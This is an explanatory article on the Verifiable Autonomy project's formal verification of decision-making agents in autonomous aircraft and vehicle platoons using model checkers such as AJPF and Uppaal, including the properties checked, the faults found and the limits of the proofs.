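# Verifying autonomous vehicle decisions: platooning and the rules of the road in the Verifiable Autonomy project

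## The method and its first use on the rules of the air, 2011 to 2014

Verifiable Autonomy was a British research project on proving properties of the decisions made by autonomous aircraft, road vehicles and robots, whose software chooses what to do next without waiting for a person. Before a new type of aircraft may enter civil airspace, its maker must convince a regulator, with evidence, that it meets the applicable rules. This process, called certification, has traditionally covered the machine, while the pilot is licensed separately. When software replaces the pilot, or the driver of a car, certifiers need a way to check the decisions that the licence used to cover.

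In *Verifying autonomous systems* (2013), the Liverpool computer scientists Fisher, Dennis and Webster pointed out that replacing the pilot with a program also brings an opportunity. A safety argument for an aircraft usually assumes that a pilot with the right information will act to keep the aircraft safe, and rarely examines the pilot's decisions further. A program's decisions can be examined more closely if its designers express its reasons in a form that another program can search. The search can then show whether the program ever chooses an option that it has grounds to think dangerous.

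The project aimed to extend this approach. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public body, funded it through a grant that the University of Liverpool dates from September 2014 to March 2019. The project's website, Verifiable Autonomy, lists three principal investigators: Michael Fisher at Liverpool, the lead university; Sandor Veres, in control engineering at Sheffield; and Alan Winfield, at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory of the University of the West of England. The partners held their first full meeting at Sheffield on 5 December 2014, according to Verifiable Autonomy's *Monthly Archives* (2014). The site's list of press coverage includes a Mail Online article, published five days later, that announced the launch under a headline about preventing robot world domination.

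Liverpool already had a way of checking agent programs. The partners wanted to find further routes to verification, cover properties involving probability and real time, establish which ethical and legal requirements are worth verifying, develop techniques for systems that learn, and build working demonstrators. According to UWE Bristol's *Verifiable Autonomy*, Bristol's share was to build robots that can behave ethically. REF 2021, the national assessment of university research, also puts "explicitly ethical robots" at the centre of Winfield's part. Liverpool and Sheffield produced the main vehicle study, on platoons of vehicles following a human-driven leader.

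### Separating decisions from control

Many autonomous systems are built in layers. The bottom layer is the hardware. Above it, a continuous control system, such as an autopilot, turns an instruction to fly a given heading into movements of the control surfaces. At the top, a separate component makes occasional large decisions, such as where to go, whether to ask for clearance, and what to do about an oncoming aircraft. Fisher, Dennis and Webster analyse each layer differently, using real-world tests for the hardware, mathematics and simulation for the control system, and logical proof for the decision-maker. Proof is feasible for the decision-maker because it receives so little information. Instead of exact sensor values, it usually receives alerts, either on or off, that some threshold has been crossed.

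The decision-maker in this work is a rational agent, a program that chooses actions based on explicit beliefs, goals and intentions, so that an engineer can inspect its reasons. It follows the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. Beliefs are the agent's information about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. These terms are metaphors for data structures. A neural network can also act autonomously, but the reasons for its actions are often opaque, which makes it a poor candidate for the decision-making layer.

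Liverpool's programming language for such agents is Gwendolen. A Gwendolen program consists of some initial beliefs, some initial goals and a set of plans, each of the form

event : guard <- deeds

The event may be a new belief, a new goal or an incoming message. When it occurs, the agent checks the guard against its current beliefs and goals. If the guard holds, the agent carries out the deeds, which may be actions in the world, messages or changes to its own beliefs. Fisher, Dennis and Webster illustrate the general idea with an agent that has the goal of eating and believes that it has money but no food. The agent adopts the goal of going to the shop, buys food, goes home, eats, and records the belief that it has eaten.

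The three authors prove that an aircraft's agent never chooses a course that it believes will lead to something bad. They do not try to prove that the aircraft never collides with anything, because nobody has an exact model of the real world and so nobody can be certain what an action will bring about. In another of their examples, a robot searches rubble for earthquake survivors. They check that whenever the robot believes it can leave an area, it also believes either that it has found a person or that the area is empty. This property holds even if the robot's sensors miss someone, so it does not guarantee that survivors are found. The authors' method establishes only that the agent's choices are right given its beliefs, and they leave the reliability of those beliefs to a separate analysis.

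### Model checking and the language of properties

The proofs come from model checking, which automatically searches all of a system's possible behaviours for one that breaks a stated property. The checker tests the property at every state and explores each branch wherever two or more things could happen next. It stops if it finds a violation and prints the path that led there. If it explores every branch without finding a violation, the property holds for every behaviour of the system. The main obstacle is state space explosion, the exponential growth in possible executions as the number of branches increases.

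A checker can search either a model of the software or the software itself. To search a model, an engineer first writes a simplified description of the program in a modelling language such as PROMELA, the input language of the model checker SPIN. The search is fast, but its result applies to the real program only as far as the description matches it. To search the software itself, the checker runs the code in a controlled environment. Java PathFinder, developed at NASA's Ames Research Center, does this for Java programs. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) extends it to agent languages built on Java, including Gwendolen, and to statements about what an agent believes, wants and intends. Checking the code directly removes the need to show that a model matches it, but the search takes far longer.

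Either way, checking requires an environment model, a simplified description of the world, vehicle and messages that supplies the agent's inputs. The simplest version contains no geography. It delivers or withholds each possible message at random, and AJPF explores both outcomes of every random choice. The model is an over-approximation because it includes every sequence of messages that could occur in reality and many that could not. If the agent never misbehaves in this model, it never misbehaves on real inputs either, as long as the list of possible messages is complete.

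Engineers state the properties in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Its main operators are these:

| Formula | Reading |
|---|---|
| □p | always p: from now on, p is true |
| ◇p | eventually p: p is true now or at some later point |
| □◇p | p comes true again and again, without end |
| p U q | p stays true until q is true, and q does come true |
| p R q | q stays true up to the point where p is true, or for good if p never is |

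The symbols ¬, ∧ and ⇒ stand for "not", "and" and "implies". AJPF adds letters for an agent's beliefs (B), goals (G), intentions (I) and actions (A), so B(exec, p) means that the agent exec believes p. A safety property states that something bad never happens, as in □¬bad. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens. A finite stretch of behaviour is enough to refute a safety property, but to refute a liveness property the checker must find a behaviour in which the good thing never happens.

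"Eventually" sets no deadline, so a reaction next week satisfies it as well as one within a tenth of a second. To express deadlines, engineers often use timed automata, which are diagrams of states and transitions with clocks that all advance at the same rate. A transition may have a condition, such as clock x having reached 2 seconds, and may reset a clock to zero. A state may have a limit on how long the system can remain in it. Engineers can then check whether a reply always arrives within five seconds of a request. The platoon study later used Uppaal, a model checker for networks of timed automata, but the aircraft studies did not.

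### Three rules, checked twice

Those studies predate the project and came from a different collaboration. Matt Webster, Michael Fisher, Neil Cameron and Mike Jump did the work with regional and European development funds through the Virtual Engineering Centre, a University of Liverpool initiative with BAE Systems, Airbus (UK) and other partners. Their later paper appeared in 2014, the year the project began, but the checker reports printed in it date from September 2012. AJPF was older still. UKRI's record of an earlier Liverpool grant, *Model Checking Agent Programming Languages*, mentions the certification of unmanned aircraft as a later use of that grant's methods.

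For their 2011 paper *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues took three rules from the British Rules of the Air, which run to some 15,000 words. The first requires two aircraft approaching head-on to each turn right if there is danger of collision. The second requires an aircraft near an aerodrome to make all its turns to the left unless told otherwise. The third forbids taxiing without permission. The researchers looked for unambiguous rules and passed over those that mention specific heights and distances. They also wanted rules that could conflict, as the first two do when an aircraft near an aerodrome meets another head-on.

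With advice from researchers at BAE Systems they wrote a simple control program in PROMELA. A component named the Executive directs the flight. It receives alerts from a sensor unit and a navigation manager, both of which raise them at random, and asks air traffic control for clearance. The head-on rule became

□(objectIsApproaching ⇒ direction = Right)

and SPIN confirmed it and the other two in milliseconds. The authors then rebuilt the Executive as a Gwendolen agent with 44 plans and checked the same rules with AJPF, now as statements about belief:

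□(B(exec, objectIsApproaching) ⇒ B(exec, direction(right)))

All three properties held again, and each took minutes or hours to check. To see whether AJPF would catch a plausible programming mistake, the researchers removed the priority that the agent gave to avoiding a collision over correcting its course. The faulty agent would begin a right turn to avoid the other aircraft and then turn left to correct its course. The researchers found the fault when they used AJPF to check the head-on rule.

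The most instructive part of the study is an exception to the head-on rule. If the oncoming aircraft drops its left wing, a sign that it is about to turn left, a sensible pilot would also turn left, because turning right would make a collision much more likely. Webster and colleagues gave their agent plans for this case, which made it break the rule as written. They then rewrote the property so that the agent must turn right if it believes that the other aircraft intends to turn right, and added similar formulas for an intention to turn left and an unknown intention. The agent satisfied all of them. The researchers see no real conflict with the rules, which allow for airmanship, the judgement expected of a competent pilot. They are probably right about pilots, but they rewrote the property after changing the agent, and model checking cannot show whether the new property is a fair reading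 of the law.

### Twenty-three properties

*Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, by Webster, Cameron and colleagues (2014), describes a larger version of the exercise. Its Executive flies a virtual aircraft, VEC123, through eleven phases from the ramp at one airport to the ramp at another. Seven subsystems report on matters such as fuel, position, traffic and air traffic control. The Executive polls them in turn, which stops them from flooding it with information and keeps the search smaller. The same agent could fly the aircraft in a flight simulator.

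The paper lists 23 properties and classes 15 of them as airmanship. The airmanship properties come from interviews with experts and cover what a competent pilot does without a written rule, such as checking the fuel before taxiing, attending to air traffic control, and diverting when a notice closes the airspace ahead. One requires the agent to stop trying to complete the mission once it is complete, which would never occur to a human pilot as a rule.

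The head-on rule shows how a sentence of English becomes a formula. The rule applies at all times, so the formula begins with □. Its condition, an aircraft approaching head-on with danger of collision, becomes the agent's belief that there is an intruder aircraft. Its instruction, to alter course to the right, becomes the belief that the aircraft has entered a flight phase named emergencyAvoid. Since the change may take a few steps of reasoning, ◇ goes between the two:

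□(B(exec, intruderAircraft) ⇒ ◇B(exec, flightPhase(emergencyAvoid)))

This later formula omits the rule's requirement to turn right, because a separate route planner calculates the turn and the authors assume it does so correctly. It also sets no deadline, so it doesn't require the aircraft to turn before a collision. The 2011 formula was stricter in both respects.

The same formula also covers two other rules, the commander's duty to take all possible measures against collision and the ban on flying dangerously close to other aircraft. The authors justify this by saying that the Executive can respond to a collision risk only by changing the flight phase, which is true of their design. But the checks were less varied than a count of 23 suggests. Six of the airmanship properties also share one pattern, □◇B(exec, polled(x)), where x is a different subsystem in each.

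A translation can also be stricter than the rule. Under one rule, an aircraft out of radio contact with its destination may not set out if the forecast there shows poor visibility or low cloud. If the agent ever believes, while at the ramp, that these conditions hold, the formula requires it to stay there permanently, even if the weather clears.

### Five hundred feet

One rule forbids flying closer than 500 feet to any person, vessel, vehicle or structure, and the formal version also covers other aircraft. Under the first formula, if the sensor warns that the aircraft is in danger of coming within 500 feet of something in flight, the agent eventually enters emergencyAvoid. The random environment model could not be used to check whether the aircraft then keeps its distance, because it represented an intruder only through messages and did not include distances or the intruder's position, heading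 and speed.

Webster and colleagues built a richer environment from a manoeuvre recorded in the flight simulator. Two aircraft fly towards each other at constant altitude. When they are 20,000 feet apart, the sensor reports the intruder and the Executive orders an avoiding turn, then resumes its course once the intruder is out of range. The environment calculates the distance throughout and gives the agent the belief separationUnsafe if and only if the distance falls below 500 feet. The safety property to verify is then □¬B(exec, separationUnsafe), meaning that the Executive never holds this belief. The property held for that single run, and then for every sensor range from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre.

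They then compared the smallest distance between the aircraft in the model, 1,129 feet, with that in the simulator, 820 feet. The distances differed partly because the modelled aircraft changed heading instantly, while the simulated one turned gradually. When they added the simulator's turn rate of 0.83 degrees per second to the model, its smallest distance fell to 929 feet, and a second check showed that the property still held. The model still keeps the aircraft 109 feet further apart than the simulator does, which is an error in the unsafe direction, but both distances are well above 500 feet.

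The random environment covers every combination of alerts, whereas the more realistic one covers a single head-on encounter with one intruder that never alters course. The paper acknowledges this loss of generality and notes that a detailed model in which no aircraft happened to approach head-on would never test the agent's response. It recommends checking the agent against several environment models at different levels of detail, and varying the intruder's starting point, speed and heading as well as the sensor range. The checked version of the Executive also contained only the plans it needs for avoidance, so the 500-foot result covers only part of the agent.

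### A requirement that failed

Not every property held at first. One requirement was that whenever the Executive has a belief about its fuel level, it eventually deletes that belief:

□(B(exec, fuel(level, L, N)) ⇒ ◇¬B(exec, fuel(level, L, N)))

Without the deletion, an old fuel reading could remain alongside a new one, and the agent might approve a route it had too little fuel to fly. AJPF reported a violation after less than six minutes. The researchers reran the check in a mode that prints the agent's full state, and found the aircraft parked at Sumburgh airport at the end of its mission, still holding a belief that it had 200 litres. They first suspected the plans for approach and landing, but these were sound. In the rest of the code, they found three points where the agent receives a fuel reading and only two where it deletes one. The missing deletion belonged in the preparations for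 taxiing at the start of the flight. They added one deed to one plan and ran the check again, which took almost two hours because proving that no violation exists requires checking every branch.

This is the best example in either paper of the method's value. The same agent had already flown in the simulator, but the fault did not appear because the aircraft carried enough fuel in every trial that the wrong figure made no difference.

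### What the authors offered a certifier

British guidance at the time expected an unmanned aircraft to be as safe as a manned one, equivalent to it in behaviour, and transparent to other users of the airspace. Equivalence to a human pilot is hard to define, but the Rules of the Air set out how pilots should make decisions, so the researchers treated conformity with them as a partial substitute. In 2011 they wrote that conformity would support an application for certification but was not sufficient evidence on its own. In 2014 they listed three items that an applicant could give a regulator: the output of the model checker, the checks against the richer environment, and the comparison of that environment with flight simulation. They called the approach a proof of concept.

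They also acknowledged the assumptions behind the evidence. The sensors, the route planner and the flight control system must each work, and each would need its own certification. Someone must have identified the right requirements and translated them correctly. AJPF would have to pass a formal assessment, known in aviation as tool qualification, before a regulator could accept its results. If an existing control system is written in another programming language, a Gwendolen or PROMELA version of it might not be accurate enough to provide useful evidence. The advantage of checking the actual code applies to agents written in Gwendolen from the start.

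Some rules may also need a more expressive logic. An aircraft that has landed must clear the landing area "as soon as it is possible to do so", and there is no obvious way to express that using □ or ◇. Webster and colleagues suggested a model checker that can handle hard time limits, such as Uppaal.

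## The platoon agent and the checking of its code, 2016 to 2017

The project's main vehicle study used two model checkers, AJPF for the decisions of a single vehicle and Uppaal for the timing of a whole group. It concerned platoons, which are lines of vehicles driving close together in which a human drives the first and the others follow automatically. The automotive industry was developing platoons to make crowded roads safer and more efficient, and they suit lorries on multi-lane roads particularly well. Keeping a steady distance is a task for conventional control engineering, but joining and leaving also require decisions because the line has to open and close while moving.

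In *Formal verification of autonomous vehicle platooning*, Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2017) describe a Gwendolen agent that makes these decisions and report what they proved about its code.

### Joining and leaving

The lead vehicle coordinates the platoon by exchanging messages with the others. A vehicle that wants to join in the middle goes through these steps:

1. It sends the leader a request, naming the member it wants to join in front of.
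2. If the platoon is below its maximum length, the leader orders that member to open a gap.
3. When the member reports that the gap is large enough, the leader sends the joining vehicle an agreement.
4. The joining vehicle's human driver changes lane.
5. The agent switches the speed control to automatic, and the vehicle closes up on the one ahead.
6. Once the vehicle is close enough, the agent switches the steering to automatic and reports to the leader.
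7. The leader orders the member behind to close the gap and then sends the new member a confirmation.

A vehicle joining at the rear needs no gap, so the leader agrees at once if there is room and no other vehicle is joining or leaving. A preprint of the same title, finished in February 2016 (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016), gives approximate distances that the journal version omits. The gap opens to about 17 metres, "close enough" means less than 20 metres, and normal spacing is about 5 metres.

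To leave the platoon, a member asks the leader for authorisation and waits for it. It then drops back from the vehicle ahead. When it reaches the maximum spacing, it returns control of speed and steering to its driver, changes lane and reports to the leader. The study does not model the handover to the driver, although it notes that a real vehicle would need a device to tell drivers whether they are in the platoon and let them take back control.

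From these procedures the authors drew five requirements. Three concern joining:

- A vehicle must not start changing lane until the leader has confirmed that it may.
- Before automatic control begins, the vehicle must approach the one ahead in the correct lane.
- Automatic steering must not begin until the vehicle is close enough to the one ahead.

Two concern leaving:

- Except in an emergency, a vehicle must not leave without the leader's authorisation.
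- After authorisation, automatic control must stay on until the vehicle has reached the platoon's maximum spacing.

Taken literally, the requirement to approach before automatic control begins contradicts step 5, where the automatic speed controller carries out the approach. The checked formulas avoid this problem by making automatic speed control depend on the lane and automatic steering depend on the distance.

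The leader handles only one request at a time because two manoeuvres can interfere with each other. Suppose one vehicle drops back to leave, while the vehicle directly behind it drops back to let a newcomer in. If the first vehicle leaves before the newcomer arrives, the two gaps merge into one that may exceed the permitted distance. If the platoon then closes up, it could hit the newcomer.

### Three layers in each vehicle

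Each vehicle's software follows the layered design of the earlier aircraft work, with an abstraction agent added between the top and bottom layers. At the bottom, feedback controllers written in MATLAB take in sensor data and continuously control speed and steering. At the top, the decision-making agent takes discrete actions, such as asking to join a platoon or switching on a controller. The abstraction agent turns a stream of distance readings into a single belief that the vehicle is close enough to the one ahead, and it turns the decision-making agent's commands into instructions that the controllers can follow.

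Engineers had more often described platoons as hybrid automata, in which a vehicle moves continuously within each state and jumps between states when something changes. Kamali and colleagues objected that this mixes decisions with control and makes the decisions hard to inspect. Their design lets AJPF check the decision-making agent alone. The abstraction agent is also a Gwendolen program, but in the proofs they grouped it with the vehicle and its surroundings, which they represented with a simplified model. If the abstraction agent reported "close enough" at the wrong distance, AJPF would not detect the error.

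### A plan for changing lane

When a vehicle wants to join, its agent adopts the goal joining(X, Y), meaning that vehicle X joins in front of vehicle Y. The printed code contains six plans for this goal, each suited to a different stage. The plan for changing lane consists of these parts:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `+!joining(X, Y) [achieve]` | The event: the agent has the goal of getting X into the platoon in front of Y. |
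| `B name(X), B join_agreement(X, Y)` | The guard begins: the agent is X, and it believes that the leader has agreed. |
| `~B changed_lane` | It does not believe that it has changed lane yet. |
| `~G set_spacing(Z) [achieve]` | It is not currently trying to adjust its distance from another vehicle. |
| `+!speed_contr(0) [perform]` | The deeds begin: put the speed under manual control. |
| `+!steering_contr(0) [perform]` | Put the steering under manual control. |
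| `perf(changing_lane(1))` | Start the lane change. |
| `*changed_lane` | Wait until the belief that the lane change is complete arrives. |

The labels in square brackets distinguish two kinds of goal. The agent carries out a "perform" goal once and drops it without checking the result. It keeps an "achieve" goal until it believes the goal is true, so when one plan ends it looks for another whose guard holds. After the lane change, it switches on automatic speed control, waits until it is close enough, then switches on automatic steering. Another plan switches on both at once if the vehicle is already close enough, as it would be after moving into a 17-metre gap. The last plan reports success to the leader, waits for confirmation and adds the belief platoon-ok, from which the agent infers that it has joined.

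The same mechanism deals with a leader that withdraws its agreement halfway through. Without the belief join_agreement, the plan for making a request is the only one of the six whose guard still holds, so the agent returns speed and steering to manual and asks again.

This recovery has two weaknesses. A wait suspends the plan, so in the printed code the agent would not respond to a withdrawal during the lane change until it believed the change was complete. The agent also hands both controls to the driver without first increasing the distance to the vehicle ahead, which a member leaving the platoon must do. The requirements for leaving do not cover a vehicle that is still joining.

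### The properties

For the check, AJPF ran the code of a vehicle called f3, which is outside the platoon and wants to join in front of a member called f1. The property for the rule on changing lane is

□(G(f3, platoon_m(f3, f1)) ⇒ (¬D(f3, perf(changing_lane(1))) W B(f3, join_agr(f3, f1))))

Here D stands for an action the agent performs, and p W q ("p unless q") means that p stays true until q is true, or forever if q never is. The formula means that whenever f3 has the goal of joining in front of f1, it does not start changing lane until it believes it has the leader's agreement. Because the formula begins with □, an agent that has lost its agreement must also not start another lane change until it has a new one.

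The authors also give a shorter formula for the case in which the agreement never comes, and for brevity they print their other safety properties in this form. The one for steering is

□(G(f3, platoon_m(f3, f1)) ∧ ¬B(f3, joining_distance)) ⇒ □¬D(f3, perf(steering_controller(1)))

The four properties of this kind are as follows:

| If the agent never believes that | then it never |
|---|---|
| it has changed lane | switches the speed to automatic |
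| the leader has agreed to its joining | switches the speed to automatic |
| it is close enough to the vehicle ahead | switches the steering to automatic |
| the leader has agreed to its leaving | switches the speed to manual |

The shorter form is weaker than the version with W. Suppose an agent switched on the steering too early and came close enough a moment later. It would then believe at some point that it was close enough, so the condition "never believes" would be false and the formula would hold despite the mistake. The shorter form catches a premature action only if the environment model also contains a run in which the missing information never arrives. According to the paper, all these properties could be expressed with W, and a certifier would be wise to ask for that version.

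The property for leaving combines two requirements, but it includes only the leader's agreement, not the distance. The authors explain that the leader agrees only after the departing vehicle has reported that its gap is open, but in their description of the procedure the leader authorises the departure before the vehicle drops back. On either account, this formula alone does not prove the second leaving requirement, on spacing, which also depends on the leader's behaviour. The only control the formula mentions is the speed control, and it omits the requirement's exception for emergencies.

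An agent that never did anything would satisfy all of these safety properties, so the researchers also checked a liveness property. If f3 has the goal of joining, does not believe that it has changed lane, and eventually receives an agreement whenever it intends to send a request, then it must eventually start changing lane. An agent that never sent a request would fail this test. As in the aircraft studies, "eventually" sets no deadline.

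All these properties, like those of the aircraft agents, concern only what the agent believes. If a faulty sensor led f3 to believe that it had changed lane when it had not, the agent could switch on automatic speed control in the wrong lane, and every property would still hold. A false message of agreement could likewise lead it to start a lane change when no vehicle had opened a gap.

AJPF's property language offers a partial remedy. *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, by Dennis, Fisher and Webster, describes statements about what is perceptible in the environment, separate from what the agent believes. The paper was already in press when the platoon preprint appeared. In its example, an unmanned aircraft has a radar that is only 90 per cent reliable, and a property can refer to a coming collision whether or not the agent has noticed it. The printed platoon properties do not use this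 feature.

### Plausible inputs and their price

The random environment model used in the aircraft studies proved infeasible for the platoon agent, which has 28 beliefs, 12 goals and 14 actions and messages. If ten inputs can each be present or absent, there are 1,024 combinations at a single step, and the search must follow each one through every later step.

Kamali and colleagues therefore limited the inputs to combinations that could plausibly occur. They supplied one small automaton for messages from other vehicles and another for the vehicle's responses to its agent's commands. For example, an agreement arrives only in reply to a request. These limits made the check feasible, but they acknowledge that the result does not establish that the agent behaves correctly on completely unexpected input. With more computing resources, they could relax the restrictions and check less likely situations.

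The first environment model mistakenly followed every command to change lane with a report that the vehicle had done so. The agent had no plans for a failed lane change, and AJPF could not find the omission because lane changes never failed in the model. The researchers discovered it in simulation, then added failed lane changes to the model and revised the agent. A random environment that could withhold the report would have included this case from the start.

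The revised model still assumed that messages get through. Kamali and colleagues justified this by saying that the platoon dissolves if communication becomes unreliable, which stops any joining or leaving. But the checked agent had no procedure for dissolving the platoon or for keeping it safe through a recoverable delay. When the researchers added these two procedures, the number of states grew so much that AJPF could not verify any property. In the preprint, they blamed the omission on "a shortcoming of AJPF". The omission is the most serious gap in the study, because the missing procedures handle the communication failures that the proofs assume do not happen.

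The published running times for the agent check differ. The journal article reports around 20 minutes in its section on the check, but its conclusion gives 12 hours for some agent properties, adding "as we have seen", although the article has not mentioned that figure before. The preprint gives 12 hours in both places. The authors probably updated one number and overlooked the other, though some properties may have taken longer.

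AJPF is slow mainly because it builds its model by executing the Java code behind every step of the agent's reasoning, inside a special virtual machine that can go back and try each alternative. Dennis and colleagues report that checks typically take minutes or hours, and days in extreme cases. They extended AJPF to export the finished model to SPIN, the faster checker from the first aircraft study. On a program that coordinates satellites, AJPF took 11 minutes and 17 seconds to build the model for the simplest property, and SPIN took 4 seconds to check it. Exporting therefore saves almost no time on a single check, but it helps when engineers check many properties on one model. The combined method also handled a complicated property on which AJPF alone crashed.

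### AJPF since 2017

The tool is still in use, and its developers have added to the software around it. In July 2024, the University of Manchester released a new version of *The MCAPL Framework* (2024), the package that contains AJPF and Gwendolen. According to the MCAPL Project, the package saves time during a check by running some operations outside the slow virtual machine.

Other work addresses weaknesses that the platoon study exposed. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020) notes that Gwendolen's only provision for actions that take time is its "wait for" construct. A 2022 paper listed by the Manchester research group Autonomy and Verification covers actions that have a duration and can detect their own failure, the kind of action a lane change requires. Dennis and Fisher's 2023 book, *Verifiable Autonomous Systems*, has one chapter on combining proofs about different components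 and another on monitors that detect, while a system is running, when reality departs from the environment model. Such a monitor could have reported the first failed lane change, but it would not have supplied the missing plans.

The basic limits have changed much less. Kamali, Linker and Fisher (2018), in *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time*, reused the platoon agent with what they call minor changes. They still described AJPF as resource-heavy and unable to check timing, and they did not repeat the earlier checks on the altered agent. Not repeating the checks weakens the claim that the actual code was verified, since even a small edit can introduce a fault. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024), a paper on a different agent language, cites experiments in which the probabilistic model checker PRISM was much more efficient than AJPF and could check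 a wider range of properties.

The clearest recent evidence comes from *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025), which describes a much smaller agent, a safety program for a robot that inspects nuclear sites. The agent's only plan stops the robot when an obstacle comes within 5 centimetres. The robot is required to stop immediately, but AJPF still could not express time limits, so the researchers proved that the agent eventually believes it has stopped. The plan itself adds this belief after giving the stop command, so the proof does not show that the wheels have stopped. The researchers tested that separately, and the robot stopped every time in the laboratory. They confirm that AJPF does not support probabilities either, and they suggest combining it with a timed model, as the platoon study did, in future work.

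AJPF still has its original advantage. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out that it checks the agent's actual code before the agent runs it, without slowing the agent down. But the Manchester group's list of work with AJPF, which runs to 2024, contains no check of a platoon agent with the two missing procedures for communication delay.

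## Timing, the whole platoon and tests on vehicles, 2016 to 2018

The AJPF checks cover one vehicle's decisions and include no deadlines, so they cannot show whether the platoon has opened a gap by the time a newcomer changes lane, or how long a join takes. AJPF is at least ten times slower than Java PathFinder and could not handle several agents at once. Kamali and colleagues therefore divided the proof between AJPF and Uppaal, and argued that the two parts together prove properties of the whole platoon.

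### Dividing the proof

Some of the platoon's requirements concern an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions. Others concern time, such as ◇≤5 finish, which means a manoeuvre finishes within five seconds. A requirement may combine the two with "and", but none requires an agent to believe something within a set time. This makes it possible to check beliefs and timing separately.

For two vehicles, the whole system is

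S = V₁ ‖ A₁ ‖ Comms₁₂ ‖ A₂ ‖ V₂

where ‖ means that the components run side by side and exchange signals. A₁ and A₂ are the agents. V₁ and V₂ are timed automata that represent each vehicle's controllers and surroundings, and Comms₁₂ is a timed automaton for the messages between the vehicles.

Each component also has a simplified version, marked with a prime. V₁′, V₂′ and Comms₁₂′ have no clocks, so a reply that must arrive within three seconds in the original may arrive at any time. They therefore over-approximate the originals. A₁′ and A₂′ have no beliefs, goals or intentions, and keep only the order of each agent's inputs and outputs.

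Let φₐ stand for the requirements on agents and φₜ for those on timing, and let ⊨ mean "satisfies". Theorem 1 is that if

(a) V₁′ ‖ A₁ ‖ Comms₁₂′ ⊨ φₐ

(b) V₂′ ‖ A₂ ‖ Comms₁₂′ ⊨ φₐ

(c) V₁ ‖ A₁′ ‖ Comms₁₂ ‖ A₂′ ‖ V₂ ⊨ φₜ

then S ⊨ φₐ ∧ φₜ. In words, suppose that each agent meets its requirements in surroundings without clocks, and that the timed platoon meets its deadlines with simplified agents. Then the full system meets both sets of requirements. AJPF checks (a) and (b), and Uppaal checks (c).

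The proof is short. Anything AJPF proves with the untimed surroundings also holds with the timed ones, because the timed ones allow fewer behaviours. Each requirement in φₐ concerns a single agent, so adding the second vehicle does not affect whether it holds. The agents' code contains no time limits, so replacing A₁ with A₁′ does not change when anything happens, and (c) also holds for S.

Theorem 2 gives the converse for timing, that if the full system meets a deadline, so does the version with simplified agents. If Uppaal finds a missed deadline, the full system, as modelled, therefore misses it too. AJPF has no such guarantee and may report a violation that depends on a delay the timed system would never produce.

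The theorem's assumptions deserve more scrutiny than its proof. Separating beliefs from time works for the authors' requirements, but it limits the requirements a certifier can set. For example, neither check could directly express a rule that an agent must notice within one second that an agreement has been withdrawn.

The proof also treats reasoning as instantaneous, but a Gwendolen agent works in cycles. In each cycle, it collects new perceptions and messages, takes one intention from a queue, carries out one step of it, and returns it to the back of the queue. A plan with several steps therefore takes several cycles, and longer if other intentions are waiting. The authors justify the assumption by saying that agents compute quickly. This is plausible when a lane change takes 15 to 25 seconds, but engineers would need to confirm it on the vehicle's own computer.

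Finally, the over-approximation relates one model to another. V₁ is a model written by the researchers, and the theorem does not prove that it matches a real vehicle.

*Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (2025) cites this division of labour as an example of how designers might obtain safety guarantees for a robot's planner.

### From agent code to a timed automaton

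To check (c), the researchers needed a simplified agent. While exploring the code, AJPF builds a model of the agent's behaviour, which here had 1,396 states and 2,361 transitions. An algorithm removed everything internal to the agent, leaving 22 beliefs, actions and messages that it exchanges with the outside. The algorithm and some further steps then shrank the model:

| Step | States remaining |
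|---|---|
| AJPF's model of the agent | 1,396 |
| Remove 650 states with no visible content, linking their neighbours directly | 746 |
| Merge states with the same visible content and the same outgoing transitions | 174 |
| Apply two further merging rules | 89 |
| Repeat the rules until the number stops falling | 34 |
| Adapt the result to Uppaal by hand | 29 |

The authors expected at least 22 states, so 34 is not far from the minimum.

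Merging states with the same content and the same transitions is safe, because they behave identically from then on. One of the further rules is looser and merges states whose next states have the same visible content, without comparing what follows. If those next states later led to different behaviour, the merged automaton could lose some of it. The authors illustrate the rule with an example but do not prove that it preserves behaviour. They also describe this stage as reducing the number of transitions, although in their figures the number rises from 519 to 560.

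The last step was manual because the two tools represent behaviour differently. AJPF records a state at the end of each reasoning cycle, so one state may contain both a new belief and an action. Uppaal needs two locations (its term for states) to represent this, with a separate signal for each event. The researchers also had to add the time limits on communication. Splitting states should have raised the count above 34, so they must have merged or dropped other states by hand.

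The timing result is weaker than the result about decisions because AJPF ran the agent's actual code, whereas Uppaal checked an automaton that people had adapted from it. Theorem 1 applies only if that automaton includes every sequence of inputs and outputs the code can produce. If a sequence is missing, Uppaal could overlook a missed deadline or an unsafe lane change.

In their preprint, Kamali and colleagues built the automata entirely by hand. As a partial safeguard, they wrote temporal formulas describing the automata's behaviour and used AJPF to verify those formulas on the agent's code. The journal article presents the reduction algorithm instead and leaves full automation to future work. Applying the earlier safeguard to the final 29-location automaton would have strengthened its link to the code.

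### The timed platoon

The Uppaal model contains a leader and three other vehicles. Each of the three combines an agent automaton with a vehicle automaton, whose clock limits how long actions take. Changing the spacing takes 10 ± 5 seconds, changing lane 20 ± 5 seconds, and closing up on the vehicle ahead 10 ± 5 seconds. The researchers based these ranges on an engineering analysis of the controllers. They treated switching the steering control and returning the speed to manual as immediate.

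Uppaal verified the properties in less than three seconds. The search is small because the manoeuvres are sequential and the leader handles only one request at a time. The authors point out that users can add more vehicles to the model, but each new platoon length needs its own check.

One property concerns the gap for a newcomer. In simplified notation, it is

A□((ready₃ ∧ front = 2) ⇒ (ordered₂ ∧ reported₂))

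A□ means "always, on every path". The formula means that whenever vehicle 3 has permission to change lane in front of vehicle 2, vehicle 2 has received the order to increase its spacing and has reported doing so. AJPF could not check this, because the formula connects one vehicle's permission to another vehicle's action. However, reported₂ becomes true when vehicle 2 reports to the leader. The model contains no measured distance, so a false report would also satisfy the formula.

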